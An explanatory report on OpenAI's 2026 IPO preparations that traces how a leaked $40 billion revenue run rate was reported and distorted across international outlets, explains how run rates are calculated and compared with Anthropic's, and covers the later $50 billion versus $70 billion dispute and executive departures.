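# OpenAI's IPO preparations and its $40 billion revenue run rate

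## The August 2026 reports and where they came from

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, founded it with several others in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It now does business through a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its products reach more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses. Its shares do not trade on any exchange. SiliconANGLE reported in June, in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), that the company was valued at about $852 billion.

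An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Before the sale, a US company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the company's finances and risks. A company may first send the SEC a draft for review without making it public, which is called a confidential submission.

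A revenue run rate, or annualized revenue, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. In the summer of 2025, for example, Muppidi explained in *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that the headline figure implied sales of about $1 billion a month. OpenAI had not taken in $12 billion in any year.

In mid-August 2026, news outlets from Seoul to São Paulo reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed $40 billion and that this strengthened its position for an IPO. The figure comes from one Bloomberg article published on August 13. OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so the number's reliability depends on who supplied it and how carefully each outlet copied it.

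### What Bloomberg reported on August 13

Bloomberg put the run rate at more than $40 billion, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, citing anonymous sources familiar with the company's performance. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The next morning, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that sales had sped up partly because of OpenAI's AI coding software, with help from subscriptions and a young advertising business, and that the core consumer business was still growing. Demand had also risen sharply for OpenAI's agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as Codex for coding and ChatGPT Work for more general jobs. OpenAI had also cut the prices of some models to win cost-conscious customers.

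The claim that the run rate roughly doubled fits earlier figures for the end of 2025. *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, 鲍's close Chinese retelling of the Bloomberg story, adds that finance chief Sarah Friar had earlier put the run rate at that point above $20 billion. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* relays a more exact figure of $21.4 billion from The Information, a technology news site. A rise from $21.4 billion to $40 billion is about 87%, so "roughly double" is fair, though a little generous if the true figure was only just above $40 billion.

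Bloomberg also compared OpenAI with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival for business customers. Both companies had made confidential submissions for an IPO, and Anthropic looked likely to list first, possibly in the autumn. Anthropic had announced in May that its revenue run rate was above $47 billion, but Bloomberg cautioned that the two companies may calculate run rate differently.

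A second problem with that comparison was that it set OpenAI's $40 billion in August against Anthropic's $47 billion in May. On August 17, Axios relayed newer Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic above $65 billion (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026), a much wider gap than the earlier comparison suggested.

### Who said what

The $40 billion figure in Bloomberg's report comes only from the unnamed people "familiar with the company's performance", who could be employees, investors or advisers on the listing. Any of them might gain from a high number before an IPO, which is a reason for caution but not for rejecting the figure. Later reporting is consistent with it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cited a Financial Times report that revenue was nearing a $50 billion pace in September.

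The growth rate for July is better sourced, because it comes from Brockman, who has access to OpenAI's accounts. On August 13 OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, with Dali Rajic, an executive from the cybersecurity company Wiz. In a note to staff about the appointment, Brockman said the run rate had risen more than 20% from June to July. IT之家, in *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026), attributed a second figure to the same note, a 32% rise in the enterprise business, meaning sales to companies. Axios, in *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026), also reported the 32% figure that day and credited DealBook, the New York Times's business newsletter, with reporting it first.

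Brockman's note makes it credible that sales were accelerating, but its published parts don't confirm the $40 billion run rate. The percentage increase it gives would be the same if the run rate had risen from $30 billion to $36 billion.

OpenAI's public announcement of Rajic's appointment, posted on its website the same day, quoted Brockman and gave the number of weekly users and business customers, but no revenue level or growth rate. Only the staff version included the sales growth. IT之家 distinguished between the two versions. *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a relayed report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, did not. It said only that Brockman had stated the 20% figure, which a reader could easily take for a public announcement.

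In June 2025, OpenAI itself disclosed a run rate of $10 billion, as Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion*. It declined to comment in August 2026. Its confidential submission that June may have been the reason, since US securities rules restrict how a company may promote itself while it prepares to sell shares. OpenAI did not explain its decision, so this is a guess.

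News of a strong July had leaked two weeks earlier. According to Quartz (2026), Friar told employees at a meeting on July 29 that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter; CNBC had seen a partial transcript. The wording is odd because a yearly pace will exceed one quarter's sales at almost any growing company, so Friar presumably meant that the run rate had risen by more in July than in the three months before. On that reading, the remark agrees with Brockman's note, though neither gives the run rate itself.

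Friar spoke to shareholders the day after Bloomberg's report. The Next Web, in *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, drew on a person at the meeting and gave the run rate as $40 billion. The article does not make clear whether Friar used that figure at the meeting or whether it came from the previous day's news. If Friar did use it, the figure would come from the company's finance chief, though privately, and not only from anonymous sources.

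### How the story changed as outlets passed it on

The meaning of the $40 billion figure was the first detail to become distorted. A run rate expresses current revenue as the amount a company would earn in a year if every month were like the last one. English-language coverage already blurred this a little. PYMNTS opened its report by describing OpenAI as "on pace to bring in annualized revenue" of that size, which mixes a current rate with a future result. Translators then had to choose between the two.

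Neves (2026), *OpenAI supera US$ 40 bilhões em receita anualizada e mira IPO*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja, correctly reports in its headline that OpenAI has passed $40 billion in "annualized revenue". *Творець ChatGPT готується до IPO* ("ChatGPT's creator prepares for an IPO"), published on August 14 by the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, correctly describes a run rate in its body, where it reports that the annual pace of revenue, on current financial results, has passed $40 billion. However, the second half of its headline wrongly states that OpenAI's annual revenue had reached a record $40 billion, when OpenAI had not yet made that much in a year.

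Other writers described the $40 billion run rate as something OpenAI had yet to reach. Luna (2026), in *OpenAI verso 40 miliardi di ricavi annualizzati*, wrote for the Italian site Affaritaliani on August 14 that OpenAI "aims" to exceed $40 billion in annualized revenue. The line under the headline called the figure a Bloomberg estimate, but Bloomberg had only repeated what its sources told it. *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth*, in the Korean paper Asia Business Daily, says in its opening sentence that the run rate has passed $40 billion, but a few lines later that it is "expected to exceed" that amount.

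The Milan daily il Giornale made the boldest claim, writing in *OpenAI punta all’Ipo con 40 miliardi di ricavi* (2026), published on August 15, that OpenAI's revenues "in 2026" could exceed $40 billion. This is a forecast for the whole calendar year, a much stronger claim than the annual pace Bloomberg reported. The Information had put first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, a figure that 金融界 repeated. If OpenAI had sold at a $40 billion annual pace from April 1, it would have added $30 billion over the remaining nine months and ended the year with about $36 billion. To reach il Giornale's total, sales would have had to rise well above the pace Bloomberg reported.

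Il Giornale also changed what had doubled. Bloomberg reported that the run rate, or level of sales, had doubled, while il Giornale wrote that OpenAI was doubling its expected growth rate from the end of 2025. A company whose annual growth rises from 10% to 20% has doubled its growth rate, but its sales have risen by only a fifth. Neither Bloomberg's sources nor Brockman had compared growth rates over that period.

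The Next Web also reported a doubling but changed the starting point, saying in its account of the shareholder meeting that the run rate was roughly double that of "a year ago". If Muppidi's report was right, the run rate a year earlier was about $12 billion, and $40 billion is more than three times that. This error makes OpenAI's growth look slower than it was, so not all of the errors in these reports made the company look better.

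Details about the source of the figure were also lost as the story spread. PYMNTS and Asia Business Daily both credited Bloomberg and said the figure came from unnamed people. The Ukrainian site Delo.ua credited Yahoo Finance and mentioned neither Bloomberg nor the anonymous sources, so its readers could not tell from the article that OpenAI had not confirmed the figure. The details match so closely that Yahoo Finance had almost certainly carried the Bloomberg story. Il Giornale named no source. On the American investing site 24/7 Wall St., the summary above *OpenAI Just Hit a $40 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) states that "the company reported staggering revenue growth", although OpenAI had declined to comment.

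Outlets also differed in how they reported Bloomberg's caution that OpenAI and Anthropic may use different methods. Delo.ua preserved it, but Luna stated as fact that the methods differ, which Bloomberg's report did not establish. Asia Business Daily kept the caution but misprinted Anthropic's run rate as $4.7 billion, a tenth of the correct figure, making Anthropic look much smaller than OpenAI when it was actually ahead.

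### What the preparations for a listing consisted of

Delo.ua's summary of its article describes OpenAI as "actively preparing" to go public. One of the two facts behind such language was the confidential submission, which was two months old by then. In a short notice of June 8, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", since some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company. It said the submission kept open the option of listing sooner. Oelofse (2026), in *OpenAI files IPO paperwork, eyes stock market debut*, also reported that there was no date, and SiliconANGLE noted that the number of shares on offer was unknown.

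The second was a reported purchase of about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. 金融界 presented it as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO. That is possible, but a buyback also relieves pressure from staff who hold valuable shares they cannot sell, and OpenAI had arranged earlier employee share sales without listing afterwards. Some outlets counted the new revenue chief as a third sign, but a company that wants to sell more to businesses would hire one whether or not it planned an IPO.

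OpenAI had not announced a listing date, exchange or share price. According to The Next Web, executives told shareholders at the August 14 meeting that they could not discuss the timing because of the confidential filing.

OpenAI had not given a date, and the outlets disagreed about when it would list. Il Giornale reported that OpenAI would list before the end of the year, after Anthropic in October. A day earlier, 金融界 had reported that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027 because Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion and advisers doubted that small investors would be eager to buy. Asia Business Daily also referred to an IPO "next year".

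## How the $40 billion run rate is calculated

The $40 billion in all these reports is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, which is how Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati defined annualized revenue in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. That puts revenue for the latest month at about $3.3 billion.

Brockman's growth figure can be used to estimate June's run rate. If July's run rate was $40 billion, up 20% from June, then June's was 40 ÷ 1.2, or about $33 billion, which is $2.8 billion for the month. June's figure would be lower because growth was more than 20%, and lower still if Bloomberg's sources meant the weeks up to mid-August rather than July. It could also be higher, since "more than $40 billion" could mean an extra billion or so. A sensible estimate for June is about $33 billion or less.

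That figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, which *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story on KSL, put at $6.7 billion. If June brought in $2.8 billion, April and May averaged slightly under $2 billion each, a run rate of about $23.5 billion. But The Information had already reported a run rate of more than $25 billion for the end of February. For all these figures to be right, sales would have had to fall in the spring and then rise by about 40% in June. It seems more likely that the $40 billion included something that the quarterly revenue did not, and a possible explanation emerged in October.

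### An estimate for calendar 2026

The table below is a rough illustration of OpenAI's full-year 2026 revenue, based on reported figures. OpenAI has not published such a calculation.

The run rate starts at $20 billion in December 2025 and rises in even steps to $33 billion in June. It is $40 billion in July, and the August figure is halfway between July's and the next reported one. From September on it is $50 billion each month, which assumes that sales stayed at about the pace reported for the end of September. Each month's revenue is its run rate divided by 12.

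| Period | Assumed run rate | Revenue in the period |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | rising from $22 billion to $33 billion | $13.8 billion |
| July | $40 billion | $3.3 billion |
| August | $45 billion | $3.8 billion |
| September to December | $50 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Whole year | | about $37.5 billion |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high. Reported revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, or $12.4 billion for the first half. Using that total lowers the full-year estimate to about $36 billion, so roughly $37 billion is a fair middle figure.

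To pass $40 billion from there, OpenAI would have needed $27.6 billion in the second half. On the assumptions above, July, August and September account for a little over $11 billion of that. The last three months would have needed to bring in more than $16 billion, an average run rate of about $65 billion, compared with near $50 billion at the end of September. A steady climb to $70 billion by December, which OpenAI was forecasting in October, would have left the year at about $39.5 billion. Il Giornale's suggestion that 2026 revenue could top $40 billion therefore looks wrong, though not by a huge margin.

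Citing Bloomberg, Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was expected to generate about $40 billion "in total this year", double its revenue of the year before. Gizmodo probably mistook the run rate for the year's total revenue. The run rate had doubled to $40 billion from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, but revenue for the whole of 2025 must have been well below $20 billion, because the run rate was only $10 billion that June.

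### What goes into the month

The formula looks too simple to argue about, but a company has to decide which days to count and which sales belong in them.

According to Muppidi in *Sources*, OpenAI calculates its run rate by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by 12. Twelve four-week periods make 336 days, about 8% short of a year. If OpenAI follows that rule exactly, a reported $40 billion run rate would be about $43 billion over a full year. This adjustment would also add about $2 billion to the second half in the estimate above, bringing 2026 revenue to about $38 billion. But "four weeks" may just loosely mean a month, in which case no adjustment is needed.

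A company could also multiply a quarter's revenue by four. This reduces the effect of an unusual month, but for a fast-growing business it gives a lower and less current figure. For OpenAI's second quarter, the result is $26.8 billion, well below any plausible annualized figure for June alone.

Yearly contracts can distort the result much more. Suppose a customer signs up for a year in July and pays $1.2 million in advance. If the seller spreads the payment over the contract, the sale correctly adds $100,000 to July's revenue and $1.2 million to the run rate. If the seller counts the whole payment in July and multiplies by 12, the sale adds $14.4 million to the run rate. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis from the share-trading platform Augment, notes that US accounting rules (GAAP) do not define run rate. Companies usually annualize recent revenue, it says, but sometimes annualize recent bookings,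 which are signed orders not yet delivered. Muppidi's description of OpenAI's method refers to revenue, and accounting rules would spread revenue from a yearly contract over the year. OpenAI has not published how it treats such contracts.

Usage-based sales have a different weakness, because many business customers pay for the amount of AI they use and don't commit to using as much next month. A bank that has Codex rewrite much of its old software in July may use it far less in August, but the formula still multiplies July's revenue by 12. Anthropic faces this risk too. Its prospectus warns that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025.

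"Annual recurring revenue" is a risky synonym for run rate because, strictly, it covers only subscriptions and contracts that a company expects customers to renew. Usage fees and advertising would fall outside it. Reporters often use the two terms interchangeably, as Mills (2026) did for OpenAI in *Scoop* in September.

### Gross and net sales

AI companies also sell through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep part of the money. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic can record either $100 of revenue and a $16 expense (gross counting) or $84 of revenue and no expense (net counting). Profit is the same under both methods, but gross counting produces a higher run rate.

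Accounting rules limit a company's choice between counting gross and net revenue. A seller that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it is the "principal" and counts gross, while one that only arranges a sale for someone else is an "agent" and counts net. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and provides the service, so it counts cloud sales in full. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff that this practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting standards.

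Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, its cloud service, and passed a cut to OpenAI. In 2024, The Information reported that this cut made up 5% of OpenAI's $3.4 billion run rate, so OpenAI was counting those sales net, including only the money it received. It counted its direct sales gross, without subtracting the share of some of them that Microsoft was entitled to.

Switching methods could change the two companies' figures by very different amounts. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar sold through Amazon and Google, so counting those sales net instead of gross lowers the revenue from them by only about 16%. If a company received, for example, 20 cents of each dollar a partner sold, switching from net to gross would make its reported revenue from those sales five times as large.

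### Anthropic's $47 billion on the same footing

Anthropic's $47 billion for May, also reported by Fortune (2026), comes from a slightly different formula. The best available description is by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Citing a person familiar with the matter, Kwok wrote that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12 and adds the two. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so this version covers almost the whole year.

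Anthropic's later accounts show that its run rate for May reflected real sales, whatever the flaws of run rates in general. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites the S-1 that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, which reports revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second. May is the middle month of the second quarter, so its run rate should be close to four times that quarter's revenue, or $46.2 billion.

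Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July, which is also consistent with its quarterly revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, or $68 billion a year. These checks do not settle the dispute over gross counting, because the quarterly revenue also includes cloud sales in full.

Net counting would cut Anthropic's run rate by about 7.5%, from $47 billion to roughly $43.5 billion, if its 2025 sales proportions still held in May 2026. According to 龙, 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for those sales, which is the 16 cents on the dollar used above, and 47% of 16% is about 7.5%. On this estimate, OpenAI's complaint about "billions" is accurate, though the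 difference of about $3.5 billion is a modest part of the total.

Adjusting for the 28-day difference could raise OpenAI's figure from $40 billion to about $43 billion. With both adjustments, the two companies' figures are almost equal, but only because Anthropic's figure dates from May. For July, net counting would still leave Anthropic at about $60 billion. Comparing revenue for the same three months avoids most of these problems. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $10.7 billion after the same 7.5% cut, while OpenAI had $6.7 billion. Even after that cut, Anthropic was ahead by around 60%.

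### What the SEC asks of such a metric

In January 2020 guidance, the SEC said that a company including its own performance metrics in a filing should clearly define each metric, explain how it calculates it, and tell investors why it is useful and how management uses it. If a metric depends on important estimates or assumptions, the company should consider disclosing them so that the number does not mislead. If the metric is an adjusted version of an official accounting figure, stricter rules require the company to show the official figure at least as prominently and reconcile the two.

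Under the guidance, a company that changes how it calculates a metric should also consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the number. If the change is big enough, the company may need to recalculate earlier figures so that investors can compare them with the new ones.

If OpenAI includes a run rate in its prospectus, it would have to settle most of the questions above, including whether the period is four weeks or a month and which partner sales count. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written in June, Futurum Group expected the choice between principal and agent to be a focus of the SEC's review of Anthropic. However, the SEC does not vouch for the prospectuses it reviews, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

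OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft, so investors and reporters had to make do with figures that other people passed on.

### $50 billion or $70 billion

Citing sources familiar with OpenAI's finances, Mills reported for Axios on September 29 that the company's run rate had reached almost $70 billion. The run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, and revenue from businesses had more than doubled. The Next Web repeated the $70 billion figure two days later.

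On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, well below the $70 billion figure. The Financial Times attributed the higher figure to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. A source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. Late that evening The Information reported that it was the estimate of one unnamed investor, who had worked from Friar's statement that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

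Reuters' account is less flattering to OpenAI. In a story carried by KSL, Reuters reported that the company itself had indicated to investors at a separate event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion. The story quotes a person who blamed the discrepancy mainly on the attempt to match Anthropic's figures. Both accounts could be partly true if Friar gave only a growth rate and a listener calculated the dollar figure, but in that case "indicated" overstates what OpenAI did.

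OpenAI did not respond to Reuters and declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Information noted that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures, so the $70 billion figure went uncorrected for nine days while the company was in talks with investors over a funding round.

An anonymous source in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) said the two numbers measured different things. According to the source, the higher figure, which Wheatley gives as $68 billion, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners to make it comparable with Anthropic's, while the $50 billion was net. If so, partner sales would have added about $18 billion a year, more than a third of the net figure.

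The reported growth rates can be used to check both the $50 billion and $70 billion figures. Friar's rate was 70%, and Wheatley gives 77% for the quarter from the investor presentation. If growth at those rates brought the run rate to $50 billion, the June run rate was $28 billion to $29 billion, or about $2.4 billion for the month. That leaves a little over $2.1 billion each for April and May out of the quarter's $6.7 billion, which fits a steady climb from February. If growth brought the run rate to $70 billion, the June run rate was about $40 billion, and June alone accounted for half of the quarter's revenue. April and May would then have run at about $20 billion a year, well below February. So the $70 billion cannot be on the same basis as OpenAI's reported quarterly revenue.

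A simpler explanation is that an investor could have reached Wheatley's $68 billion by applying Friar's 70% to the $40 billion run rate reported in August (40 × 1.7 = 68). That would have been a mistake, because the 70% was counted from the end of June and the $40 billion already included July's growth of more than 20%. This is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence, but it agrees with The Information's account of one investor's estimate and does not require $18 billion of partner sales.

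The dispute also casts doubt on the August figure. Dina relays a later report in The Information that the $40 billion included revenue OpenAI had received from Microsoft's Azure sales. Those payments stopped around April, when the two companies updated their agreement, so OpenAI could not expect that income in the following year. Whoever supplied the number may have included it for a fair comparison with the end of 2025, since the older run rates presumably included it too.

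This may explain the mismatch with the second quarter. Adding a little over 20% to June's run rate of $28 billion to $29 billion gives about $35 billion for July, on the basis OpenAI was using in September. The Azure revenue could account for much of the $5 billion difference from the $40 billion figure, and growth in early August for some of the rest, but nobody has reported how much each contributed. If the $35 billion is about right, OpenAI's sales were growing as fast as Brockman said, but from a lower level than the one reported in headlines.

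On October 9, the day after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly through growth in its enterprise business. The company had given investors that forecast in the funding talks. There were now two reported figures of $70 billion, an estimate of September's sales and a target for December.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so worried investors sold shares in its suppliers and other AI companies instead. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8% on October 8, Wheatley reported, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. Among chipmakers, Intel fell 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Both indexes had opened lower before the Financial Times published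 its report, so the report caused only part of the day's fall. US technology futures were rising again by the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

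## What raised OpenAI's sales, and why they levelled off

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Some shareholders had hoped for more, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. ChatGPT was growing more slowly, and the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had put competitive pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up since it released a series of new models in July.

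Of the products that Bloomberg's sources credited in August with raising sales, only advertising has a reported dollar figure. Outsiders therefore can't divide the growth by product, though they can divide it between businesses and consumers.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

With Codex, a programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. Since 2025, OpenAI has included a limited amount of Codex use in its paid ChatGPT plans and sold more separately. Companies can also build on OpenAI's models directly and pay by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word on average. An agent that works on a program for an hour uses far more tokens than a person asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Existing customers' bills can therefore grow quickly, which raises OpenAI's sales even without new customers.

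Codex had more than 8 million users after a sevenfold rise in five months, according to a July 15 headline on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, linked from 鲍's article. The headline did not include the number of paying users.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, told staff on July 29 that the company had fallen behind Anthropic in coding and needed to catch up, but that Codex's growth was encouraging. 赵 reports in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话* that Taylor also said heavy users of Claude Code had run up large bills and begun looking for alternatives. That helps OpenAI, though customers who switch to save money could return to Claude Code if it becomes cheaper.

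OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work, its more general agent, to companies. Reports of the product's growth don't include figures. At the July 29 meeting, Friar and Taylor attributed OpenAI's faster growth to ChatGPT Work, Codex and the new GPT-5.6 models. These causes overlap because customers use the models through the agents.

At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4, Brockman said that business customers brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, called Codex a key driver of sales growth and reported that Brockman wanted to combine it more closely with ChatGPT.

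### Subscriptions and advertising

Subscribers pay OpenAI a fixed fee, usually monthly. The first paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, cost $20 a month when it launched in 2023. Companies pay for each employee who uses a business version. This income is steadier than usage fees, but it grows only when more people subscribe or existing subscribers move to more expensive plans.

OpenAI counted more than one billion weekly users in the summer of 2026, but most people use ChatGPT for free, so the figure is a poor guide to subscriptions. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Citing the same report, Sherwood News wrote that OpenAI had also missed ChatGPT's revenue target for 2025 and several monthly revenue targets in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had two million business customers, twice as many as a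 year earlier.

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who don't pay. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by early December they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. That is about 6% of a $50 billion run rate, or roughly $3 a year for each weekly user.

OpenAI plans to show ads more widely, but it also needs advertisers to spend more. MediaPost's *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026) argued in August that many advertisers would not raise their budgets until OpenAI improved its tracking tools. These tools show whether an ad led to a sale, and without them advertisers have difficulty justifying moving money from Google or Meta.

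### The July acceleration

In September, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that the run rate had risen 20% overall and 32% in the enterprise business in July, according to 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. Those figures are almost the same as the ones in Brockman's staff note.

The 20% growth figure probably refers to OpenAI's total revenue, because Friar applied it to the whole company in September. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC story about Friar's August 14 meeting with shareholders, gives 20% as the growth of consumer revenue alone. Total growth would then have been about 25%, which also fits Brockman's "more than 20%".

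At the August meeting, Friar also said that businesses now supplied most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 40% at the start of the year, when consumers supplied about 60%. OpenAI had not expected businesses to reach 50% until the end of 2026, a forecast Axios had reported only the day before the meeting.

By a rough estimate, businesses accounted for nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's sales growth in July. The estimate assumes that the June run rate was $28.5 billion, the middle of the range that fits OpenAI's later figures, and that businesses and consumers each supplied half of July's revenue. With growth of 32% for businesses and 20% overall, annualized business sales would have risen from about $13 billion to $17 billion, and consumer sales from about $15.5 billion to $17 billion, or 10%.

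The same June run rate, $28.5 billion, fits Friar's remark of July 29 if Friar meant that the run rate rose more in July than in the whole second quarter, as 赵 also assumes. Growth of 20% from that level adds $5.7 billion. The run rate was already above $25 billion at the end of February, so it probably rose by less than $4 billion between then and June. Friar could also have meant that July's run rate was higher than four times second-quarter revenue, or $26.8 billion, which is also true but less impressive.

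赵 also passed on an outside estimate that the run rate was close to $60 billion by the end of July. It assumed a rise from $25 billion to $42 billion in the second quarter and about another $17 billion in July. July's growth would then be around 40%, twice what Friar later reported, so the estimate was far too high.

Growth continued after July. According to an August 20 headline, also on 华尔街见闻, Friar told an all-staff meeting that the run rate had risen 35% so far in the third quarter. The table below applies the reported growth rates to the same June figure of $28.5 billion.

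| Date | Reported growth since June | Approximate run rate |
|---|---|---|
| July | 20% | $34 billion |
| August 20 | 35% | $38 billion |
| End of September | 70% to 77% | $48 billion to $50 billion |
| End of November | none reported | $50 billion |

The August 20 figure is close to the $40 billion that Bloomberg reported a week earlier. Rapid growth in early August may therefore account for more of the $40 billion than the July figures alone suggest, and the discontinued Azure income may account for less.

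The run rates in the table are consistent with reported quarterly revenue. *Open AI missar målen* (Ploog, 2026) cites a Reuters report that third-quarter revenue rose about 50% to $10 billion. Dividing the table's run rates by 12 and adding the three months gives just under $10 billion, assuming September was between the August and end-of-September levels.

### What lower prices do to revenue

OpenAI cut prices in the summer in response to Anthropic and to open models, which anyone can download and run. In their accounts of Bloomberg's report, neither 鲍 nor 金融界 specifies which OpenAI models became cheaper or by how much. A price cut can raise or lower revenue.

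Suppose a customer uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, and OpenAI lowers the price to $6. Suppose also that each million tokens costs OpenAI $4 in computing power.

| | Tokens used | Revenue | Computing cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price, $10 | 100 million | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| New price, usage up 50% | 150 million | $900 | $600 | $300 |
| New price, usage doubled | 200 million | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |

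After a 40% price cut, usage has to grow by about 67% to keep revenue where it was. After a 20% cut it has to grow by 25%, and if the price is halved, usage has to double. In the last row, OpenAI's run rate rises by a fifth, but the money left after computing costs falls by a third. A company that wants to show fast sales growth before an IPO might accept that for a while, especially if its costs are falling.

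The price cuts reduce customers' bills at once, but new projects and new customers may take months to arrive. The strong third quarter suggests that the cuts did not hurt revenue much, though the new models came out at about the same time and may have hidden the effect.

### A new revenue chief and a week of departures

Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace software company Slack, became OpenAI's revenue chief in December 2025. Rajic replaced Dresser in August, the second appointment to the job in less than a year. OpenAI announced that Dresser was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and Dresser wrote on LinkedIn of a "difficult decision to leave". But *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) cited a Fortune colleague's sources, who suggested that OpenAI had decided to let Dresser go.

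OpenAI changed its chief revenue officer just after a month in which enterprise sales had grown by almost a third, so poor recent results are unlikely to be the reason. However, Fidji Simo, who ran most of OpenAI's main businesses, had left in July for health reasons, and Brockman had taken over the revenue organization. Brockman then chose Rajic for the job (Forlini, 2026, *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?*).

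Rajic had spent years selling to large companies, most recently in cybersecurity, where OpenAI wanted to expand. OpenAI sells its models for preventing hacks and breaches under the name Daybreak, and had added several levels of access to it on August 10. Rajic also follows a sales method that scores possible deals on eight points, such as who controls the budget and who else is competing, partly to forecast revenue more accurately. A former colleague told Forlini that investors would look for predictable revenue before the IPO.

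Rajic took over a commercial organization of about 1,200 people, and staff told Forlini that constant change had exhausted them. The changes continued when Kaylin Voss, who led sales in the Americas, decided to return to Salesforce after five months at OpenAI.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's longtime chief operating officer until he changed roles earlier in the year, announced his departure in the same week as Dresser. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reported three departures outside sales: head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke and chief futurist Joshua Achiam. Former product chief Kevin Weil had left in April.

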